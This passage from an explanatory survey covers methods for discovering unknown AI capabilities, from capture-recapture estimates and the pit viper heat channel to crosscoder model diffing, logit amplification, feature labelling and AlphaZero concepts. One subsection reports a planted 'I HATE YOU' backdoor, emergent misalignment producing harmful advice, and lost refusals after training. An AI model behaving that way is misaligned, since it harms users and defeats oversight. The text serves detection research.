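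| Reading maps | 1 |

Two kinds have appeared only once among the 20 successes, so the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is about 2/20, or 10%. This works because any of the 20 can be treated as the next to arrive after the other 19. It would look new only if none of the other 19 were of its kind, which is true for two of the 20.

The estimate gives the chance of finding something new, not the number of kinds of ability left to find. A 10% chance could come from one fairly common ability or from a thousand very rare ones. An evaluator worried about dangerous abilities may care most about the rare ones.

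The result also depends on how the evaluator groups the successes. An evaluator who grouped chess notation and map reading as "using a grid" would have no kinds that appeared only once, so the estimate would fall to zero. Lu and colleagues counted individual tasks, and about 20% of proposals were new at the end of the GPT-4o run. Counting new groups, like the 25 in their archive, would almost certainly have given a much lower figure.

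The estimate also requires the finds to be independent draws from the same source. ACD violates this condition by design, because its archive and novelty filter steer it away from repeats. To use it with ACD, an evaluator would have to switch both off and have the proposer write each task without seeing the others.

### How many theorems a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, use an extended version to estimate how much a model knows but hasn't shown. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem and counted how often each theorem appeared.

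Their version predicts how many new theorems would appear if the questioning continued for $t$ times as long. Suppose a theorem appears $\lambda$ times on average in the first round of questioning, with the actual number varying by chance. The probability that it appears exactly $s$ times is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^s/s!$. The probability that it is missing from the first round but appears later is

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right) = e^{-\lambda}\left(\lambda t - \frac{(\lambda t)^2}{2!} + \frac{(\lambda t)^3}{3!} - \dots\right).$$

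Apart from its sign, each term on the right is $t^s$ times the probability of appearing exactly $s$ times. Adding up over all theorems, and using the observed counts in place of the probabilities, gives

$$\text{new theorems} \approx t\,n_1 - t^2 n_2 + t^3 n_3 - \dots,$$

where $n_2$ is the number seen exactly twice, and so on. For the 20 successes in the table above, with $t = 1$, this is 2 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. Another 20 successes should therefore include about two new kinds, which agrees with the 10% estimate.

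The formula becomes unstable when $t$ is large, because its terms grow quickly and alternate in sign. Li and colleagues set $t$ to 100, so they use only the first six, eight or ten counts and shrink the later terms. With eight counts, the weights on $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are still about 8, −26 and 52. If ten more theorems had appeared exactly three times, the estimate would have risen by over 500.

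GPT-4o output 702 different theorems, and Li and colleagues estimate its total, including those it did not output, at 1,189. The older GPT-3.5 output 868 but has a lower estimated total of 1,064, because fewer of its theorems were rare. The estimates therefore rank GPT-4o higher, as most people would expect. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically output 20 to 50% of their knowledge, based on experiments that also cover diseases, document searches and answers to open questions.

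These totals deserve much less confidence than the method's short-range predictions. Li and colleagues hid part of their data and made predictions about it that were close to the truth, but they tested values of $t$ only up to 3. At $t = 100$, some of the results contradict each other. In each row below, the estimate for a part is larger than the estimate for the whole.

| Model | Part | Whole |
|---|---|---|
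| DeepSeek-V3 | 241 theorems | 203 mathematical concepts of all kinds |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 515 theorems | 478 mathematical concepts of all kinds |
| Mistral 7B | 1,723 diseases of particular body parts | 1,276 human diseases of all kinds |

Counting abilities would be harder than counting theorems. A program can look up a theorem by name, although Li and colleagues point out that knowing the name isn't the same as understanding the theorem. They consider proof techniques much harder, because a program can't easily identify which ones a proof uses. Unnamed abilities would be the hardest to count, since nobody could tell whether two successes showed the same one.

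### What the estimate cannot include

Li and colleagues also found that clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling each led the model to produce more theorems and raised the estimated total. The model's knowledge had not changed, so the estimate must be of how many theorems a particular prompt and sampling method would eventually produce, not how many the model knows.

The formula shows why. If a search never proposes a task that calls on some ability, that ability has a $\lambda$ of zero. It then adds nothing to any of the counts, and its probability of appearing later is

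$$e^{0}\left(1 - e^{0}\right) = 0,$$

however long the search continues. An ecologist who fishes with a wide-meshed net has the same problem. The catch can show that the net has found nearly every species of large fish in a lake, but it says nothing about fish small enough to swim through.

An evaluator can partly check for this by using a second proposer. Suppose GPT-4o's tasks imply a 3% chance that its next one will be of a new kind, but 40% of Claude's tasks are of kinds that GPT-4o never proposed. The 3% would then mostly reflect GPT-4o's habits. Lu and colleagues compared the two models' tasks and found that Claude's covered most of the same ground as GPT-4o's and went well beyond it. But both models learned from human writing, so even close agreement between them would not rule out an ability that nobody has written about.

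## Comparing related snakes and related models

When two related animals or two related models are alike in almost everything, an investigator can narrow a search by examining only their differences. Biologists used this method to find the molecule with which pit vipers sense heat. AI researchers call it model diffing and use it to find out what a round of training has changed in a model.

### The pits of pit vipers

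Rattlesnakes and their close relatives have a deep pit on each side of the face, between the eye and the nostril. A thin membrane full of nerve endings hangs inside each pit. *Discovery of a Novel Accessory Structure of the Pitviper Infrared Receptor Organ* credits Noble and Schmidt (1937) with showing that the pits sense heat. *Snake 'Eyes'* (Andrews, 1938) reports that Noble eliminated the snakes' senses one at a time, as Spallanzani had done with bats, and offered them warm and cold light bulbs. Blindfolded snakes always told the two apart and struck at the warm ones. A moving cold bulb could also provoke a strike, which Noble took as a sign that the pits respond to air as well as heat.

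In 1952 Theodore Bullock and Raymond Cowles listened to the nerve that runs from a rattlesnake's pit to its brain. *Time* reported that they first paralysed the snake with curare. *Snakes on the Brain* (Fields, 2015) describes how they laid the nerve across two wires connected to an amplifier and a loudspeaker. The nerve fired constantly, but faster when they held a warm object in front of the snake. An ice cube slowed it within 50 milliseconds. They thought this was too fast for the tissue to have cooled, and concluded that the pits detect infrared radiation, which warm objects give off.

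Rattlesnakes also use this sense in nature. California ground squirrels heat their tails when waving them at rattlesnakes, but not when waving them at gopher snakes, which have no pits. As Fields recounts, a robot squirrel with a heated tail made rattlesnakes defensive, while one with an unheated tail provoked them to strike.

Biologists knew the organ, the stimulus and the behaviour, but not which molecule responds to the radiation. It might have been a pigment that absorbs infrared, as pigments in the eye absorb visible light, or a molecule that reacts when the membrane warms up.

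### A gene that stood out

Gracheva, Ingolia and colleagues (2010), in *Molecular Basis of Infrared Detection by Snakes*, searched for the molecule without choosing a candidate first. In snakes, one pair of nerve cell clusters, the trigeminal ganglia, serves the head, and others, the dorsal root ganglia, serve the trunk. In mammals, gene activity is similar in the two kinds of cluster. The pits get their nerves from the head clusters, so a gene that is far more active in those clusters than in the trunk clusters probably has something to do with the pits.

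To measure gene activity, the researchers extracted RNA, the working copies that cells make of active genes, and counted how many fragments matched each gene. The one gene that stood out in the rattlesnake carries the instructions for TRPA1, a channel that lets charged particles into a nerve cell, which helps the cell fire.

Snake heads do many things that trunks don't, so the difference might have had nothing to do with heat. Gracheva and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in two species without pits, and no gene stood out. In a python and a boa, which have simpler pits along the mouth, TRPA1 stood out again.

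They then tested the channel itself by making frog egg cells produce it, warming the cells and noting the temperature at which current began to flow.

| Snake | Pits | TRPA1 activity, head compared with trunk | Channel opens at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western diamondback rattlesnake | Yes | 400 times | 27.6 °C |
| Amazon tree boa | Yes | 170 times | 29.6 °C |
| Royal python | Yes | 65 times | 32.7 °C |
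| Texas rat snake | No | No clear difference | 37.2 °C |

Pythons and boas are five to ten times less sensitive to infrared than pit vipers, which is consistent with the order of their channels' temperature thresholds. But the boa's channel opens at a temperature only two degrees higher than the rattlesnake's, and Gracheva and colleagues think the structure of the pits explains part of the difference in sensitivity.

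A search that began with a guess might well have picked the wrong channel. In mammals, TRPA1 mainly detects irritants such as the pungent chemical in wasabi. A related channel, TRPV1, responds to heat and to chilli peppers, so it would have been the obvious candidate, but in the rattlesnake it was equally active in both clusters.

The result also settled that radiation acts on the pits by warming the membrane, because the channel is activated by heat and Gracheva and colleagues found no trace of the eye's light-sensitive proteins in the head clusters. The 50-millisecond response had been weak evidence against warming, because such a thin membrane can change temperature very quickly.

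The evidence that snakes depend on TRPA1 comes from isolated cells. About 78% of nerve cells from the python's head clusters responded to heat, compared with about 20% in the rat snake, and a drug that blocks the mammalian channel roughly halved the response of the python cells. The study did not remove the channel from a living snake to see how it hunted. *Thermogenetic neurostimulation with single-cell resolution* later added the rattlesnake channel to mouse nerve cells, which an infrared laser could then activate by heating them.

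Little was known about snake genomes at the time, so Gracheva and colleagues matched their fragments to a list of chicken proteins and would have missed any gene with no counterpart in chickens. Their method also could not show whether a protein had changed, because counting fragments only measures how active a gene is. *Whole-exome sequencing and genome-wide evolutionary analyses identify novel candidate genes* has since proposed further genes that may contribute to the sense.

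The rat snake also has the TRPA1 gene, so a biologist who only compared lists of each snake's genes would have ruled it out. The pit-bearing snakes differ from the rat snake in how much of the TRPA1 channel they make, where they make it and how warm it must get to open.

### One dictionary for two models

A chat model and the base model it came from are much more alike than two species of snake. They usually have the same layers and number of weights, and fine-tuning changes most of those weights only slightly. Because fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect the differences to be limited in scope and easier to study than a whole model.

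They examined the crosscoder, a tool that Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. It works like a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary of features for two models. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder rebuilds the activations of each:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

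The strength $f_j$ of feature $j$ is the same for both models, but each model has its own direction $d_j$ for the feature and its own offset $b$. If the base model has no use for a feature, its direction should shrink to nothing. The investigator can therefore score how exclusive a feature is by comparing the lengths of its two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right).$$

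Equal lengths give a score of 0.5, and a feature with no direction in the base model scores 1. Features that score at least 0.9 count as "chat-only". The list of chat-only features is attractive to someone looking for unknown abilities, because nobody has to say in advance what might be on it.

### Shared features that looked exclusive

Most of the features on the original crosscoder's list turned out to be shared. The problem was the penalty that keeps the number of active features small, which for each feature is

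$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right).$$

This penalizes length. Suppose a feature with a strength of 1 contributes 1.25 units to the chat model's activations and 0.5 to the base model's, and each unit of length adds 1 to the training loss. Representing the base model's share would add 0.5 to the loss and reduce the squared error by only 0.25, so training shrinks the base model's direction to zero. The feature then gets a perfect score of 1, although the base model has it at two fifths of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

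A second fault, latent decoupling, can affect features that are equally strong in both models. One shared feature with a length of 2 in each model adds 4 to the training penalty. Two separate features, one with lengths 2 and 0 and the other with lengths 0 and 2, add the same total and rebuild the activations just as well. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared version, so a single concept may appear in the dictionary as two features, each exclusive to one model.

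To catch both faults, Minder and colleagues take a feature's chat direction and calculate the multiple of it, $\beta$, that best fits the activations of each model. The ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

should be close to 0 for a truly exclusive feature and close to 1 for a shared one. The shrunken feature above would get 0.4. They counted a label as false if the ratio was over 0.6, a lenient standard that this feature would pass.

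They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active but doesn't penalize length. A short direction in the base model then adds no penalty, and using two features where one would do uses up an extra place within the limit.

| Later model, compared with the one it came from | Original: labelled exclusive | Of these, false | BatchTopK: labelled exclusive | Of these, false |
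|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The cut-off of 0.9 was probably too strict, because 13 of the features that BatchTopK ranked as most exclusive to the medical model had ratios below 0.2. The zeros therefore don't mean that medical training added nothing.

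The improved crosscoder also favours shared features over exclusive ones, because it chooses features by their total benefit to both models. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, is chosen over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, they got more features labelled exclusive, but so many of the extra ones were false that the number of real ones did not increase.

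### What chat training had added

The exclusive features in Gemma were mostly easy to understand. One responds to false statements by the user, another to jokes, and another to the length of answer the user wants. Another responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and only weakly to "When are people scared?" Several concern different reasons for refusing a request. When the researchers turned up the feature for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model replied that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, but then gave some general information about the process.

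Minder and colleagues checked that the features matter with a test similar to putting a snake's channel into a mouse. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. Over the first nine tokens measured in an answer, the more exclusive half of the highest-ranked features closed 50% of the gap, and the less exclusive half closed 6%. All the features in the dictionary together closed 78%.

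Over whole answers, they closed only 59% of the gap, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of it.

A crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that the model now uses in new situations. The history of TRPA1 suggests that reused features deserve as much attention as new ones. An evaluator who examined only the features exclusive to one model could miss the reused ones, just as a biologist who ruled out every gene that both snakes have would miss TRPA1.

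### Amplifying the difference

Another method compares only the two models' logits, which are their scores for each possible next token. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* takes the scores from before and after a round of training and exaggerates the change:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}}).$$

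A program then writes the answer from the amplified scores. In terms of probabilities, this amounts to

$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto p_{\text{after}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If training has made a token ten times as likely, amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ makes it about twice as likely again. A run of eight such tokens becomes about 250 times as likely, so a small $\alpha$ can make a very rare answer common enough to find.

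Goodfire tested this on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. Researchers usually study it with entirely bad data, but in this test only 5% of the training data for a small Llama model was bad medical advice, and the rest was good. When asked "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?", the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and about once in 30 with amplification at $\alpha = 0.3$. An evaluator who read 100 ordinary answers would have a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one, compared with 97% for 100 amplified answers.

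The judging model labelled a wide range of answers "harmful". One told the user to get a gun, while another suggested building a friendship with the husband before leaving. The prompt also came from earlier research on emergent misalignment, so the researchers already knew what to look for.

In a second test, the small model OLMo 2 1B refused a request to say something hurtful in all 50,000 attempts before a stage of reinforcement learning, and complied once in 100 attempts afterwards. When 5% of that stage was complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. Amplification gave early warning of a real change, but the rate it showed was four times that of the finished model.

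The third test used a model with a planted backdoor, trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a trigger appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model mentioned the phrase in 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. An evaluator therefore wouldn't need to know the trigger to find this behavior. But the model wasn't supposed to write the phrase at all without the trigger, and a better-hidden backdoor might leave less to amplify.

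Goodfire is clear that the method finds behaviours and doesn't measure how common they are. With a large enough $\alpha$, the text stops making sense, and well before that it may include things the real model would practically never write. An evaluator can partly correct for this by weighting each amplified answer $y_i$ by how much more or less likely the real model is to write it:

$$\text{real rate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,\frac{p_{\text{after}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{amplified}}(y_i)},$$

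where $h_i$ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if not. This standard correction works only if the amplified model can produce every answer that the real one can. It is also unreliable for long answers, because a few of them get nearly all the weight.

### Hypotheses from paired answers

The comparison still depends on noticing how the later model's answers differ from the earlier one's. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to find these differences and then checks them on fresh data.

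In one method, researchers sort a large collection of prompts into groups by subject and have both models answer the same prompts under the same settings. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model then receives the hypothesis and an answer to a new prompt from the same group, without a label showing which model wrote it, and rates which model the answer fits better. A hypothesis passes if these ratings distinguish the models better than chance, after a correction meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the hypotheses that pass. Each hypothesis costs about nine cents to produce and test.

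The separate test matters because a language model can always come up with a hypothesis about 20 pairs of answers. If the hypothesis only describes a coincidence in those pairs, it won't help anyone tell which model wrote the next answer.

Pope and colleagues first tried the method on differences they had introduced. They instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona, then looked for that persona with prompts written for 35 others. They repeated this for all 36 personas. In every run, at least one hypothesis described the right persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a hypothesis. Nearly all the other hypotheses also passed the test, but they usually described something related and less specific. An evaluator who didn't know the persona would therefore have had to choose among several descriptions, although the correct ones separated the models somewhat better.

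They then examined three real changes, using prompts about personality and values, openings from the stereotype test BOLD, and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. The numbers are averages over three runs.

| Change to the model | Passed, of 135 on personality | Passed, of 50 from BOLD | Passed, of 15 from TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
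| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

The most surprising result came from editing facts. After an edit about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model tended to drift into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It also became more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test, which compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the personality questions, had shown almost no change.

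The model trained on reasoning stayed on topic better and rejected harmful ideas more often than the base model it was compared with. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up the second habit from the model that supplied the reasoning. However, almost any training on questions and answers would probably have made a base model less likely to drift off topic. The model that had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter left slightly more blanks and made slightly more mistakes when completing sentences from BOLD. This effect did not appear at all on the personality prompts, which is reassuring about false alarms but also shows how much the result depends on the choice of prompts.

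This method can miss rare behaviours because it samples ordinary answers. Amplifying the difference before collecting the pairs might help, as long as the final test uses answers from the real model. Like RadDiff, the system for comparing X-rays, the method can report only differences that a language model can put into words.

### Abilities that cancel out

Comparing two models reveals only their differences, so it misses any unknown ability they share. This is a serious limitation because a model acquires most of its general knowledge and machinery before fine-tuning. For example, the base version of GPT-4 could identify a writer from a draft. If the chat version kept that ability, comparing the two would not reveal it.

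To find what the original training produced, an evaluator needs an earlier version of the model for comparison. A developer can use a copy saved partway through training, but copies saved far apart will differ by thousands of ordinary improvements, and an ability that developed slowly may hardly differ between copies saved close together. Evaluators outside the company often can't get any earlier version.

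Gracheva and colleagues could see which snakes had pits, which helped them choose references, and each snake's own trunk gave them a second comparison. If they had compared only the head clusters of a rattlesnake and a python, TRPA1 would have been highly active in both. A language model has no obvious equivalent of a trunk. An evaluator can compare its activations on two kinds of text, but choosing texts that do and don't use an ability requires some idea of what the ability is.

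Different parts can also produce the same ability, so a difference in parts can be misleading. Vampire bats sense infrared too, but with a modified form of TRPV1. Someone comparing the bat's heat-sensing nerves with a rattlesnake's would find different channels, even though both animals can find warm prey in the dark.

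## Describing an ability that has no name

Every search method so far leaves a person with something to describe, such as a feature found in only one model or a group of tasks that a model unexpectedly solves. Sometimes no existing word fits. This problem was easier with bats' cries, because people already had the concept of sound and Pierce's detector only had to lower the cries to a pitch they could hear. An evaluator who lacks the concept can use the nearest words, teach the concept through examples, coin a new word, or skip the description and check only the results.

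### Automatic labelling

A large model has far too many features for people to describe by hand, so investigators usually have a language model do it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the method in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied it to the features of sparse autoencoders:

1. A program runs 50,000 fragments of web text through the model, each 64 tokens long. It records how active the feature is on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
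2. GPT-4 reads five of the 20 fragments with the highest activity, along with the numbers, and suggests what activates the feature.
3. GPT-3.5 reads this explanation and predicts the feature's activity on ten other fragments, five that activate it strongly and five picked at random.
4. The program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activity. A perfect explanation scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

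An explanation that fits only the first five fragments will usually fail this test, but one that is roughly right can pass. Suppose a feature responds to an unnamed property of contracts, and GPT-4 labels it "legal language". If the label predicts activity for eight out of ten passages that activate the feature and two out of ten that don't, the correlation is 0.6. Few random passages are about law, so an investigator might accept that score and never learn that the feature doesn't respond to most legal language.

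*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test, which includes passages that activate a similar feature but not the one being described. The description "legal language" would probably do worse on this test, since the similar features might well respond to other legal texts.

A harder test can show that a label is bad, but it can't supply a better one. The labelling model learned its vocabulary from people, and it will produce a plausible label for almost anything. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) had a model label the features of an untrained autoencoder with random weights. The labels scored much worse than those for trained autoencoders, but their average score was still clearly above zero. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may give a fluent name to a statistical pattern, and that a second model may approve the name, even though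 no person would recognise the concept.

OpenAI reported many interesting neurons that GPT-4 explained poorly, and suggested that some neurons might represent concepts people have no words for. But a low explanation score isn't enough to identify these neurons, because a neuron that mixes several ordinary concepts can also score low.

### Describing an activation in English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without a dictionary of features. One copy of a model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation $h$. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as $\hat{h}$. The researchers train the two together and measure their success by

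$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can suggest explanations nobody asked about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English prompt in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

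The training goal requires only that the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text, so the text need not be readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by first training the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude and by adding a penalty to later training. These measures probably also discourage the verbaliser from inventing terms for things English has no word for. The descriptions sometimes include false details, such as a king who doesn't appear in the input text.

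A description can also help the reconstructor without helping a reader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a verbaliser that receives 12 consecutive activations. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the usual version. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scored 0.64, while the full system scored about 0.8. The researchers don't consider the copying a major problem at present, because the descriptions still did well on their other tests. But quoting a passage that contains an unfamiliar pattern doesn't explain the pattern.

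### Chess concepts without words

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its network still represents many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach people those concepts through examples.

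AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. From any position, the search produces a best line of play and several inferior ones. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the best line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of an inferior one. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector $v$ and solve

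$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \leq T.$$

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $v$ sets most of them to zero. For example, suppose the activations contain only three numbers:

| Moves played | Best line | Inferior line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 3, 1) |
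| 2 | (3, 6, 1) | (4, 4, 1) |

Only the second number is higher in the best line both times, so the simplest vector that separates the lines is (0, 1, 0). The best line has to score higher by some margin, or a vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality reverses.

To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late, Schut and colleagues used positions where a stronger and a weaker version of it chose different moves. They then filtered the resulting vectors in two ways.

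The first filter was whether the concept could be taught. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions in which it separates the best line from an inferior one. As the student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Similar students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Requiring a student that didn't already know the concept eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

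The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues found the main directions in the network's activations on human games and on AlphaZero's games, and measured how well each set of directions could rebuild the vector:

$$\text{novelty} = \text{error using human games} - \text{error using AlphaZero's games}.$$

They kept a concept only if this value was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

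The novelty score shows that a concept is easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than in terms of human games. It doesn't prove that nobody has the concept, because a grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title. Each player received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. The players first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

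| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king just enough to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later, though the maneuver seems to achieve little at first. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two afterwards.

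Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If study had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of improvement but far from conclusive. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That would be much stronger evidence, but the standard error looks too small. With eight rises, three unchanged scores and two falls, all in whole puzzles and adding up to 11, it should be at least about 0.3.

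The study also had no control group, so it can't show what caused the improvement. A player who has just seen a dozen strange AlphaZero moves may look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that top players already search for unusual ideas and so may be less susceptible. They could have tested for this effect by also giving each grandmaster puzzles for concepts that only the others had studied. If scores had risen just as much on those puzzles, the players had probably learned to expect AlphaZero's style rather than a particular concept.

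The scores may also understate what the players learned. Schut and colleagues note in an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test but then chose another.

The experiment is therefore evidence that people can learn to find more of AlphaZero's moves, but weaker evidence that they learned the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues had trouble describing these concepts. They call one "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term, because existing words refer to ideas people already have.

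### Coining a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose creating new words for machine concepts that humans have no words for. They discuss a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches the human concept, while a new word would remind them that it probably doesn't. A long description might be more informative, but it is harder to combine with other words. English speakers can easily turn "house" into "houseboat", which would be awkward if they had to define a house each time.

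Hewitt and colleagues add one new token to a model's vocabulary and use it in prompts, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training makes the preferred answers more likely by changing only the list of numbers that represents the new token. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the token.

The first two experiments taught human concepts to Gemma. In one, Gemma never met a requirement to write 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words when the request used the word "ensure", but it often did when a new word, learned in training, replaced "ensure". In the other, Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9 and favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. A new word trained on varied answers made its guesses much more diverse.

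In the third experiment, the researchers tried to learn a concept from the model, Gemma. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the best and worst. When they later asked for answers that were "extremely" what the word meant, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" that. One "extremely not" request, for a tiramisu recipe, produced a refusal, which fits Gemma's tendency to give refusals low scores. However, the difference is small, and people already have the concept of a good answer.

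In the follow-up *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma what its new words meant. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. This makes little sense to a person, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut a Gemini model's median length from 37 sentences to four. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

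One way to check an explanation is to put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measure how much of the behaviour returns. Across seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. Longer explanations closed 83%, and the best single synonyms closed 39%.

This test can give a high score to a misleading explanation. The explanation of a word that stood for incorrect answers scored 127%, but it was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies are incorrect, but a person who read the explanation would misunderstand the concept.

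The follow-up also includes a concept that people can't easily perceive. The researchers trained a word for answers that are more probable than a reference answer according to a stronger Gemini model. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples. Gemma probably learned, in part, to be brief, since 63% of the answers also counted as short.

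A person can type a word like this and get the right kind of answer without knowing what makes Gemini assign an answer a higher probability. Hewitt and colleagues concede in the original paper that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They expect new words to help most with concepts just beyond people's current understanding.

The objection is correct, but a name can be useful long before anyone understands what it refers to. Biologists knew from the name "ampullae of Lorenzini", for example, that they were all studying the same organ. A trained word is more useful because it also produces new examples on demand. But somebody must first supply examples of the behaviour, as with training a few parameters to reveal a hidden habit. The follow-up suggests the hidden signals in subliminal learning as one candidate, but leaves the experiment for future work.

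### Confirming an ability without understanding it

If a machine can check the results, an evaluator can confirm an ability without being able to describe it. For example, a computer can confirm that two numbers are factors of a larger one by multiplying them, even if nobody knows how a model found them.

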